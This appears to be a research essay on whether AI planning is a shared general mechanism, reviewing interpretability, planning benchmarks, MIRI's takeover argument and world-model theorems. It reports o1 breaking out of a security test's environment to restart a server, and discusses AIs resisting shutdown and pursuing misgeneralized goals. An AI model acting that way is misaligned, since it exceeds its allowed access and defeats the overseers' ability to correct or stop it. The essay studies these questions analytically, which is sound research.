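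The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the reasoning model, the reasoning model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either vector to the base model had no such effect. Reasoning training had apparently connected a representation the base model already had to a new behaviour.

This shows that the model reused something across two stages of training, but not that it reuses a mechanism across two tasks. The direction also explains only part of backtracking. It was active in many passages where the model did not backtrack, and weak or absent in some where it did. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, though the steering vector had a much larger effect. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals can trigger backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model.

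### Confidence in mathematics and science

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, calculated separate directions for different sets of questions, which Venhoff and colleagues had not done. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. Three of their five question sets were mathematical, and the other two were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge.

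They studied the moments when a model had just proposed an answer and could have stopped. After each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each digit. If it gave 7 a probability of 0.4 and 8 a probability of 0.6, for example, its stated confidence was (0.4 × 7) + (0.6 × 8) = 7.6. For each set of questions, they then subtracted the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence to get a confidence direction.

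Within each model, the directions from any two sets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. If each kind of question had its own unrelated direction, the similarities would have been close to zero, so separate copies are unlikely, at least for stated confidence.

The confidence directions also affected backtracking. Cheng and colleagues measured the probability that the next word after a proposal would be "wait", "but", "hmm" or similar. Adding the best direction for each model lowered this probability by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. In every model, the best direction came from a set of mathematical questions, but it also worked on the science and general-knowledge questions.

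The researchers calculated a second direction from the difference between a model's final proposal, after which it stopped, and its earlier ones. This direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but had little effect on stated confidence. Stated confidence differed by only about 0.6 to 1.2 points on the ten-point scale between adding and subtracting this direction, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction.

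One possible reason is that confidence comes earlier in the process. A driver who doubts her route may check the map, but handing her a map doesn't make her doubt the route. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in the words associated with each direction. In one model, the confidence direction was associated with "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The second direction was associated with words such as "however" and with the marker that ends the reasoning, so it may act more directly on what the model writes next.

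#### Changing course without going anywhere

Most of this apparent replanning left the answer unchanged. Across about 9,400 runs, the models proposed an answer roughly eight times per run, but about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer. In those runs, the three models proposed that same answer an average of 8.6, 6.0 and 4.7 times. The models followed at least half of their non-final proposals with a word such as "wait", then usually arrived at the same answer again.

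A model that writes "wait" and then repeats its answer has not replanned. Some of these checks may still be useful, because the model can't predict which ones will reveal an error. The model may also have found a better argument for the same answer. Cheng and colleagues did not study changes of approach before a model proposes an answer, and more of those may be genuine replanning.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of less backtracking throughout a response. Adding a small amount of the confidence direction from the start shortened responses by 8% to 20% on average. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. One model lost the most accuracy on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, where it fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. AIME has only 30 problems, so this difference is uncertain, but changing course plausibly matters more when the first approach is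 often wrong. Most of the lost accuracy returned when the intervention began only after the model had written 5,000 tokens.

This is the best evidence in these studies for a shared component, the third of the four claims. The same adjustment changes how often a model reconsiders its answers in mathematics, science and general knowledge. But a component that affects whether a model stops or continues is not a planner, and this one also influences answers to general-knowledge questions, many of which need recall more than planning. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a direction can control backtracking when researchers add it artificially, even if the model uses it less in normal operation.

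We could therefore predict that a model which reconsiders its answers too readily in mathematics will also do so in chemistry, but not that it will find a good new approach in either subject after abandoning the old one.

### The same puzzle with unfamiliar words

Researchers can also test for a general skill without looking inside a model, by changing a planning problem's vocabulary while keeping its structure. A common problem is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build a particular stack. If block A is on block B and the goal is B on A, the plan is to lift A, put it on the table, pick up B and place it on A.

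Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues created a disguised version of Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld. The rules are the same, but picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object, and stacking one block on another becomes "overcoming" it. A program that searches through the possible moves is unaffected because it uses only the rules, but a language model that relies on what it has learned about blocks, hands and tables can no longer use that knowledge.

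In early tests, GPT-4 solved some ordinary Blocksworld problems but very few of the disguised ones. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. It did far better on both versions but still solved a much smaller share of the disguised problems.

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp ran a broader test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave several leading models problems from a range of planning domains and checked the plans with a separate program. When the problems used ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known planning program that uses search. All the language models did worse with meaningless names, but the drop was smaller than in earlier tests, and it may be smaller still for newer models.

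These come closest to testing the strongest of the four claims, because a model given a renamed problem knows only the rules and the goal and must work out the rest. The improvement since GPT-4 suggests that reasoning models have become much better at this. The remaining drop suggests that the models of 2025 still relied partly on familiar words, so they planned less well without domain knowledge.

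But renaming a puzzle doesn't make it a completely new domain. A model that solves it may have learned how stacking puzzles work and recognised the same structure under different names. It might also have seen the disguised version during training, since Valmeekam and colleagues published it years ago. Nor does failing the puzzle prove that a model has no general planner. The difficulty may lie in applying the rules, as it may for people who find one version of the Tower of Hanoi harder than another. For instance, the model may lose track of which strange word refers to which action.

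A better test would combine new names with rules that don't match any familiar puzzle. Researchers could compare a model's first attempts with its results after practice. Good first attempts across many such puzzles would be strong evidence for the fourth claim, even if nobody had found the mechanism responsible.

### Do abilities grow together across domains?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of this form:

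P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds on 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended this method beyond METR's own software tasks. Horizons were broadly similar for programming, competition mathematics and science questions. They were far shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen, but grew at a similar rate. The comparison is only approximate because METR had to estimate how long people would need for many of the tasks.

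If one planning component were the only limit on performance, and tasks of equal length needed about the same amount of planning, we would expect similar horizons in every domain. The short horizons for operating a computer suggest that something else limits models there, perhaps reading the screen or clicking in the right place, but they don't show that a model uses a different planner for those tasks.

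A shared component that improves over time could explain the similar growth rates. But developers add computing power and training data for many domains at once, which could improve several separate mechanisms together, just as ageing can damage several at once. The comparison is consistent with any of the first three claims. It provides little evidence about the fourth, because the models had already learned a great deal about mathematics, science and programming before METR compared them.

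A more informative experiment would change only how the model reads and controls the screen. Researchers could give it an accurate written description of each screen and a reliable way to click on any item it names. If its horizon for operating a computer then rose to match its horizon for programming, planning probably hadn't been limiting its computer use.

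## Does skill at steering many outcomes require a shared mechanism?

The longer a task takes, the more can go wrong. A system that completes long tasks in several domains must therefore be able to deal with obstacles in all of them. Some people who warn about advanced AI expect this ability to be general, so that a system which gets around the ordinary obstacles in its work would also get around people who tried to stop it.

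### Two versions of the argument

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2023 that success on long tasks goes together with something like wanting. Long tasks keep running into surprises, so a system can finish them reliably only if it turns back towards its target after each one. From the outside, it looks as if the system wants to reach the target. Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does, and doesn't claim that the system feels desire or resembles a person inside. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in which we wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

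According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an AI that completes long tasks in an unpredictable world needs both general skills for anticipating and adapting to obstacles and a disposition to keep pursuing its objective. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which finds another plan when an opponent spoils its first and keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. MIRI expects such an AI to treat people as obstacles too, if they get in its way, try to change its goal or try to switch it off.

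Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their examples is a security test of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model had to break into a server and retrieve hidden text, but a mistake in the test had kept the server from starting. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the server and had it print the text.

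People can use these examples to support two different claims:

- The behavioural version is that any system which succeeds at varied tasks full of obstacles will steer persistently towards its targets.
- The mechanistic version is that training on some tasks builds a component for getting past obstacles, and that this component also works on other tasks.

The behavioural version is close to true by definition, as Soares himself remarked, so we can't use it to predict broad skill from narrow training. Suppose a company trains a system to deliver parcels, and the system copes expertly with closed bridges, floods and strikes. We can say that it steers parcels persistently. But we would already have to know that it succeeds at programming before we could conclude from the behavioural version that it would also persist with a failing computer program. The mechanistic version does support that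 prediction, if the part of the system that handles closed bridges can also handle programming errors and the system knows enough about programming.

The prediction that AI will resist human interference also depends on general planning skill being one mechanism. A system could get past every closed bridge and do nothing about an operator reaching for the off switch, even though an observer could describe both as obstacles. Stockfish does nothing to stop someone from closing the program, even when it is about to win. MIRI accepts that persistence alone doesn't make Stockfish dangerous, but it expects "the exact same mechanism" that makes an AI useful on long tasks to make it resist human interference.

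### Can a system replan without wanting anything?

In one of many replies to Soares's argument, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that language models already met the behaviourist definition of "want". If someone asks a model how to achieve X and keeps reporting new obstacles, the model will keep suggesting ways round them. If the person then asks about Y, the model will help with Y instead. But arguments about AI risk usually concern wants that people can't control or test for, and people can do both with a want that changes with the prompt. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "want".

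One defender of Soares replied that a model which wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something. On this view, people should first settle whether success on long tasks goes with wanting, and then ask whether developers will be able to see and control what future systems want. Another commenter suggested looking at the whole system, because a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards X is pursuing X, even though the model may have no goal of its own. Several people on both sides agreed that the situation could change if developers trained models heavily by rewarding success on long tasks, since the goal might then become part of the model, where it would be harder to read or replace.

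Soares has also argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a large and unpredictable world. A biologist running ten experiments, each with four possible results, would have to prepare for 4¹⁰, or more than a million, sequences of results. A useful system would have to keep thinking as the results came in. His critics answered that people could ask the system a new question after each result. For example, a system might work on a six-month project while a reviewer rated each hour's work by how promising it looked. The system would then learn to take steps the reviewer liked, and might never pursue the project's final result. The critics admitted that this could make the system less effective.

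In Christiano's example, the planner is separate from the goal. A model could have a single component that finds ways round obstacles to any target, yet have no target until someone supplies one. The mechanistic version would then be right about the model's skill, but we would still not know whether the model had the disposition that MIRI describes. Conversely, a system could be tenacious at a hundred tasks because a separate mechanism made it tenacious at each one. Tenacity across many tasks is therefore weak evidence of a shared planner.

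### General-purpose search

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, offered such a reason in 2022. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for it. The process need not generate whole plans and test them one by one. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops usually starts with whatever is hardest to arrange, perhaps a free hour, then picks a shop near where she will be and leaves the exact route for later.

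A planner of this kind can use itself to solve parts of a problem. To find a route from the depot to a customer across the river, it can look for a route to the bridge and then one from the bridge to the customer. Both are route problems like the original, with different endpoints. A planner built for a single destination couldn't do this, so Wentworth thinks breaking problems into parts favours planners whose goal can change.

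Search also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. One general way to produce them is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. If a driver ignores the layout of the streets, the shortest route is a straight line. Suppose she has found a detour of 6 kilometres and is considering another bridge, which in a straight line is 4 kilometres from her and 3 kilometres from the customer. The trip over that bridge must be at least 7 kilometres, so she can rule it out without looking at the streets. The same heuristic works for any customer in the city. Wentworth concludes that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, which would allow a single planner to serve many goals.

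His third point is that one general mechanism can be smaller than many separate solutions. In a city with 100 addresses there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 different trips, counting each direction separately. A system could store a route for each trip, or store one map and one search procedure. In a neural network, a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to take any value. More settings of the whole network then produce that solution, so training is more likely to find it.

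This argument is persuasive when the training tasks are numerous and varied. A van that makes only three trips would need less memory for three stored routes than for a map and a planner. The argument also leaves out the time that search takes. *Orthogonality is Expensive* notes that agents that learn directly from reward usually have no clean division into world model, goal and planner, and may do badly when the reward changes. Developers still favour them because they do the heavy computation during training and can then act quickly. For many varied tasks, search therefore needs less memory than stored responses but takes longer, and the balance will differ between tasks.

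Even a planner that serves every goal in a city may be no use outside it, since straight-line distance doesn't help anyone debug a program. Wentworth answers that the method for producing heuristics can be general even if the heuristics are not, and engineers have shown that this is possible. LAMA, the planning program that Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared with language models, works out heuristics from the rules of whatever problem it receives. One of its methods assumes that actions never undo anything, so in Blocksworld the hand would still count as empty after it had picked up a block. LAMA fits the strongest claim about general planning skill fairly well because it needs only the rules and the goal. But someone has to write down the rules, and it can still fail on large problems. Real cities and offices don't come with a list of rules, so a trained system would also have to learn how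 each new domain works.

### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Wentworth's reasons concern what training is likely to produce. In 2019, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had asked the stricter question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might have a model of the world and a goal, and search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* gives a more cautious version of the conjecture, that a system that behaves like an agent is probably built like one.

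A lookup table seems to be a counterexample. Suppose a delivery robot uses a table that lists every situation it might face and the best move in each. The robot would take sensible detours without predicting or comparing anything. But the table would be enormous. If each of 100 streets can be open or closed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, even for one starting point and one destination. Dovetail's version includes the word "probably" partly because a system of realistic size couldn't contain such a table.

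Garrabrant suggested instead that the only practical way to fill in a table like that might be to use something that plans. He therefore widened the conjecture to allow the agent-like structure to be in the system, in the history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to our attention. One reply raised the *Sphex* wasp, which responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time. The wasp may not search for anything, but it evolved by trial and error across many variations on its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution.

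The wider conjecture is more plausible, but much less useful for predicting transfer. A robot with a planner and a robot with a table both have planning in their history, but only the first can plan now. If the city builds a new bridge, the first robot can use it as soon as it learns the bridge exists, but the second can't use it until the engineers, or whatever system they used, produce a new table.

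Nobody has settled the conjecture, and Garrabrant mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms so that it was true, useful and faithful to its original spirit. Dovetail argues that either answer would help with AI safety. If the conjecture is largely true, people could estimate from a system's behaviour how agent-like it is inside. If it is false, a system could perform well in a wide range of environments without being built like an agent, and Dovetail thinks such systems would be less dangerous.

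### What the world-model theorem proves

One part of an agent-like structure, a model of the environment, is easier to define. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned such a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that people use the term "world model" for many things, including programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimates P̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

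The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions, sees the current state completely and never chooses at random.
- The agent accepts any goal that consists of up to *n* subgoals in order, or of a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

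The error in the recovered probabilities is then no larger than

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

where *P* is the true probability. If *P* is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If *n* is 10,001, it is at most about 0.007. Longer goals therefore require more accurate knowledge.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot uses a ferry that runs on time with probability 0.7. Its goal is to take the ferry ten times and win a bet on how many of those trips are on time. Before the first trip, it must press one button to bet on at most *k* on-time trips, or another to bet on more than *k*.

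| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A robot that always takes the better bet changes buttons between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7. Someone who saw only its button presses could work out that the ferry's chance of being on time was between about 0.65 and 0.74. More trips would narrow the range, and similar bets would reveal the other probabilities.

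Goals that concern only the next step don't have this effect. To get to the depot in one move, an agent needs to know which move is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals put no useful limits on the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the fourth assumption, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

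Later papers removed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. The ferry bets show why this limit makes sense. A robot that picked its button by tossing a coin would win half of the bets whatever the ferry did. No robot can win more than all of them, so the coin-tossing robot's success rate would always be at least half the best possible, even though it knew nothing about the ferry.

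Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required the agent to do well only on average over a set of bets. The paper also proves that when the right choice depends on something observed earlier, an agent that seldom chooses wrongly must have a memory that differs according to what it observed. A driver who hears on the radio whether the bridge is open, for example, has to remember it until she reaches the turn. Nayebi stresses that an agent has to keep only the distinctions its tests examine, so doing well on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee the knowledge that another set requires.

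#### From a world model to a planner

These theorems don't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode a world model, and they note that this doesn't mean the agent uses one for planning. Their theorem assumes nothing about what is inside the agent, so it also applies to an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. Someone could recover the ferry's reliability by looking up the right bets in the table, although nothing predicts what the ferry will do when the table is used to choose an action.

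The theorem also begins with an agent that already succeeds at many goals. But the proof uses only *n* fairly simple goals from this large set, which brings the theorem closer to the mechanistic version of the AI-risk argument. An agent that learned just those goals would, in principle, have enough information to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest this could help explain why AI systems sometimes show abilities nobody trained them for.

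Having the information is different from being able to use it. Someone who had memorised the right bet for every ferry in a city would know enough to work out the quickest route across it, but learning the bets might not have taught her how to do so. We would therefore need separate evidence that training had produced a planner that could use the information.

The conclusion also applies only to the environment in which the agent learned. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changes in an environment requires strictly more knowledge, including causal knowledge, than reaching new goals in the same environment. A system that can reach any address in one city may have learned nothing useful in a chemistry laboratory.

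### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

If difficult tasks could be solved in only one way, we could infer a system's mechanism from its success. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a weaker claim in 2024, the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. For example, almost any method will get a robot to the house next door, but far fewer will get it to any address in a city when any combination of streets might be closed.

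In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of this for neural networks. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if each unit in the second network's layer matches some weighted combination of the units in the first network's corresponding layer. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, except perhaps for scale. The first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and the task makes full use of the units in the earlier layer, then those units must also be strongly aligned.

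The reason is that the units are nonlinear. A common type outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which the output rises steadily. This puts a bend in the network's response at the threshold. If the two networks' units didn't match, their bends would be in different places, and the next layers couldn't be weakly aligned.

Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of units in a layer that the task forces any successful network to use in this way. If the first network has *d* units in that layer, then

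share of matching units ≥ *m* / *d*

If a task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% of the units must match. If it needs only 10, the theorem guarantees a match for only 10%, and the rest may differ. A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, networks that are weakly aligned at the final layer must also be aligned at the earlier layers.

These results give some support to generalizing about planners that solve the same hard task. Such planners might be more like emeralds, which are all one mineral, than like jade, which turned out to be two. But the theorems apply to networks with little or no spare capacity, and today's large networks may have plenty. The first theorem also assumes weak alignment at the start.

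The theorems also compare two networks on the same task, so they don't establish whether one network's skill would transfer to a different task. Two excellent chess networks might be almost identical inside and still be unable to play shogi.

One way to bridge this gap is to treat everything a network does as a single, very hard task. A network that has to plan rhymes, programs and journeys might not have room for three separate planners, so it would have to share parts between them. This is Wentworth's argument about size again, and it depends on how much room the network has for the tasks it must learn. Developers keep increasing both the room and the range of tasks, so it's hard to say whether networks are becoming more likely to share parts for this reason. Lack of room can't be the only cause of sharing, because Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap between languages in Claude 3.5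 Haiku than in a smaller model.

### Broad skill without a shared planner

None of these arguments shows that broad skill requires a shared planner. Matthew Barnett describes an alternative in *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (2020). His agent identifies which of several situations it is in and runs a stored routine for it. In one version, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad that was always red during training. If red ground is to the left, it sets the left thruster to 45% and the right to 50%. If red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings, and if red ground is directly below, it sets both to 35%. If it later encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, it will fly competently to the crater.

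Barnett argues that an agent like this could become very capable if it had enough routines, some of which might prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that this is still optimisation, and that what the agent optimises depends on the current situation. He also thought that an agent would need to search to become capable enough to be dangerous. Another critic pointed out that finding the fastest route to Paris already involves search, and asked why humans had evolved to search if collections of rules work just as well. Barnett replied that he had never meant to exclude search from the routines, and that the error in his example comes from the rule that chooses between them.

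Whether the routines share a component, such as a single search program, matters most for predicting transfer to new situations. If each routine has its own component, the agent's skill extends only to the situations its routines cover.

Flexible behaviour can even come from parts that do not plan. One commenter on Barnett's post gave the example of ants, which can search for food together by following simple rules. The rules usually work, but sometimes the ants follow one another in a circle, occasionally until they die, whereas an ant with a map of the area would presumably leave the circle.

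Eric Drexler took the idea of broad skill without a single agent much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a limited task such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a design. Together they could do almost anything people want done, without any one system pursuing its own goals across all of them. A delivery company might use separate services for forecasting demand, planning routes and answering customers. Improving the route-planning service would not make the one that answers customers any more persistent.

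Drexler's collection can still extend its skills to new domains, because some of its services develop new services. AlphaZero's generality similarly lay in its training method rather than in any one player. If the development services were fast enough, the collection might acquire new skills as quickly as a single general planner would. We should then expect broad skill, but not one goal or one planner behind it. MIRI's prediction that an AI will treat people as obstacles would need a separate argument for each service or for the way people had connected the services.

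### Equal scores with different results elsewhere

Barnett and Drexler describe imaginary systems, but experiments show that training doesn't always settle what a real system will do in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied agents in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the right end, still avoiding the hazards on the way. Their skill carried over to the new levels, but it served a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

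Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability. If they changed the contrast of the picture, for example, an agent might no longer play properly. An agent can therefore depend on features of its training that have nothing to do with planning.

Systems can also differ after the same training. In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported training 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies learned from the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and the random starting values of their final layer. On new examples like those used in training, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

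Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis reported a similar effect in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). They trained small networks to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works for "The walrus will sing". For "The walrus that can swim will sing", the same rule produces "Can the walrus that swim will sing?", so a network has to find the auxiliary of the main clause. With some mixtures of training sentences, networks with different random starts learned different rules, even though the networks did equally well on sentences like those they had trained on.

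These results are consistent with the contravariance principle because the usual test sentences were easy enough that a network could get most of them right by a shortcut, such as checking whether the two sentences contained the same words. The networks also had more capacity than they needed. If the training had included many sentences for which the shortcut failed, the networks would have had less freedom to differ. This agrees with Nayebi's point that a system needs to make only the distinctions that affect its performance on its tasks.

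Neither language experiment involved planning, but researchers could use the same method to test the AI-risk argument. They could train twenty copies of an agent on deliveries, programming and puzzles, changing only the random starting values, and keep the copies that scored equally well. They could then give these copies a kind of obstacle that never came up in training, such as a simulated operator who announces that she is about to end the task. If only some copies tried to stop her, their skill at the training tasks would be a poor guide to how they treat people. If every copy tried to stop her, that would support MIRI's prediction, at least for agents with this design and training. The researchers would still have to look inside the agents to find out whether the same part handled both the operator and closed roads.
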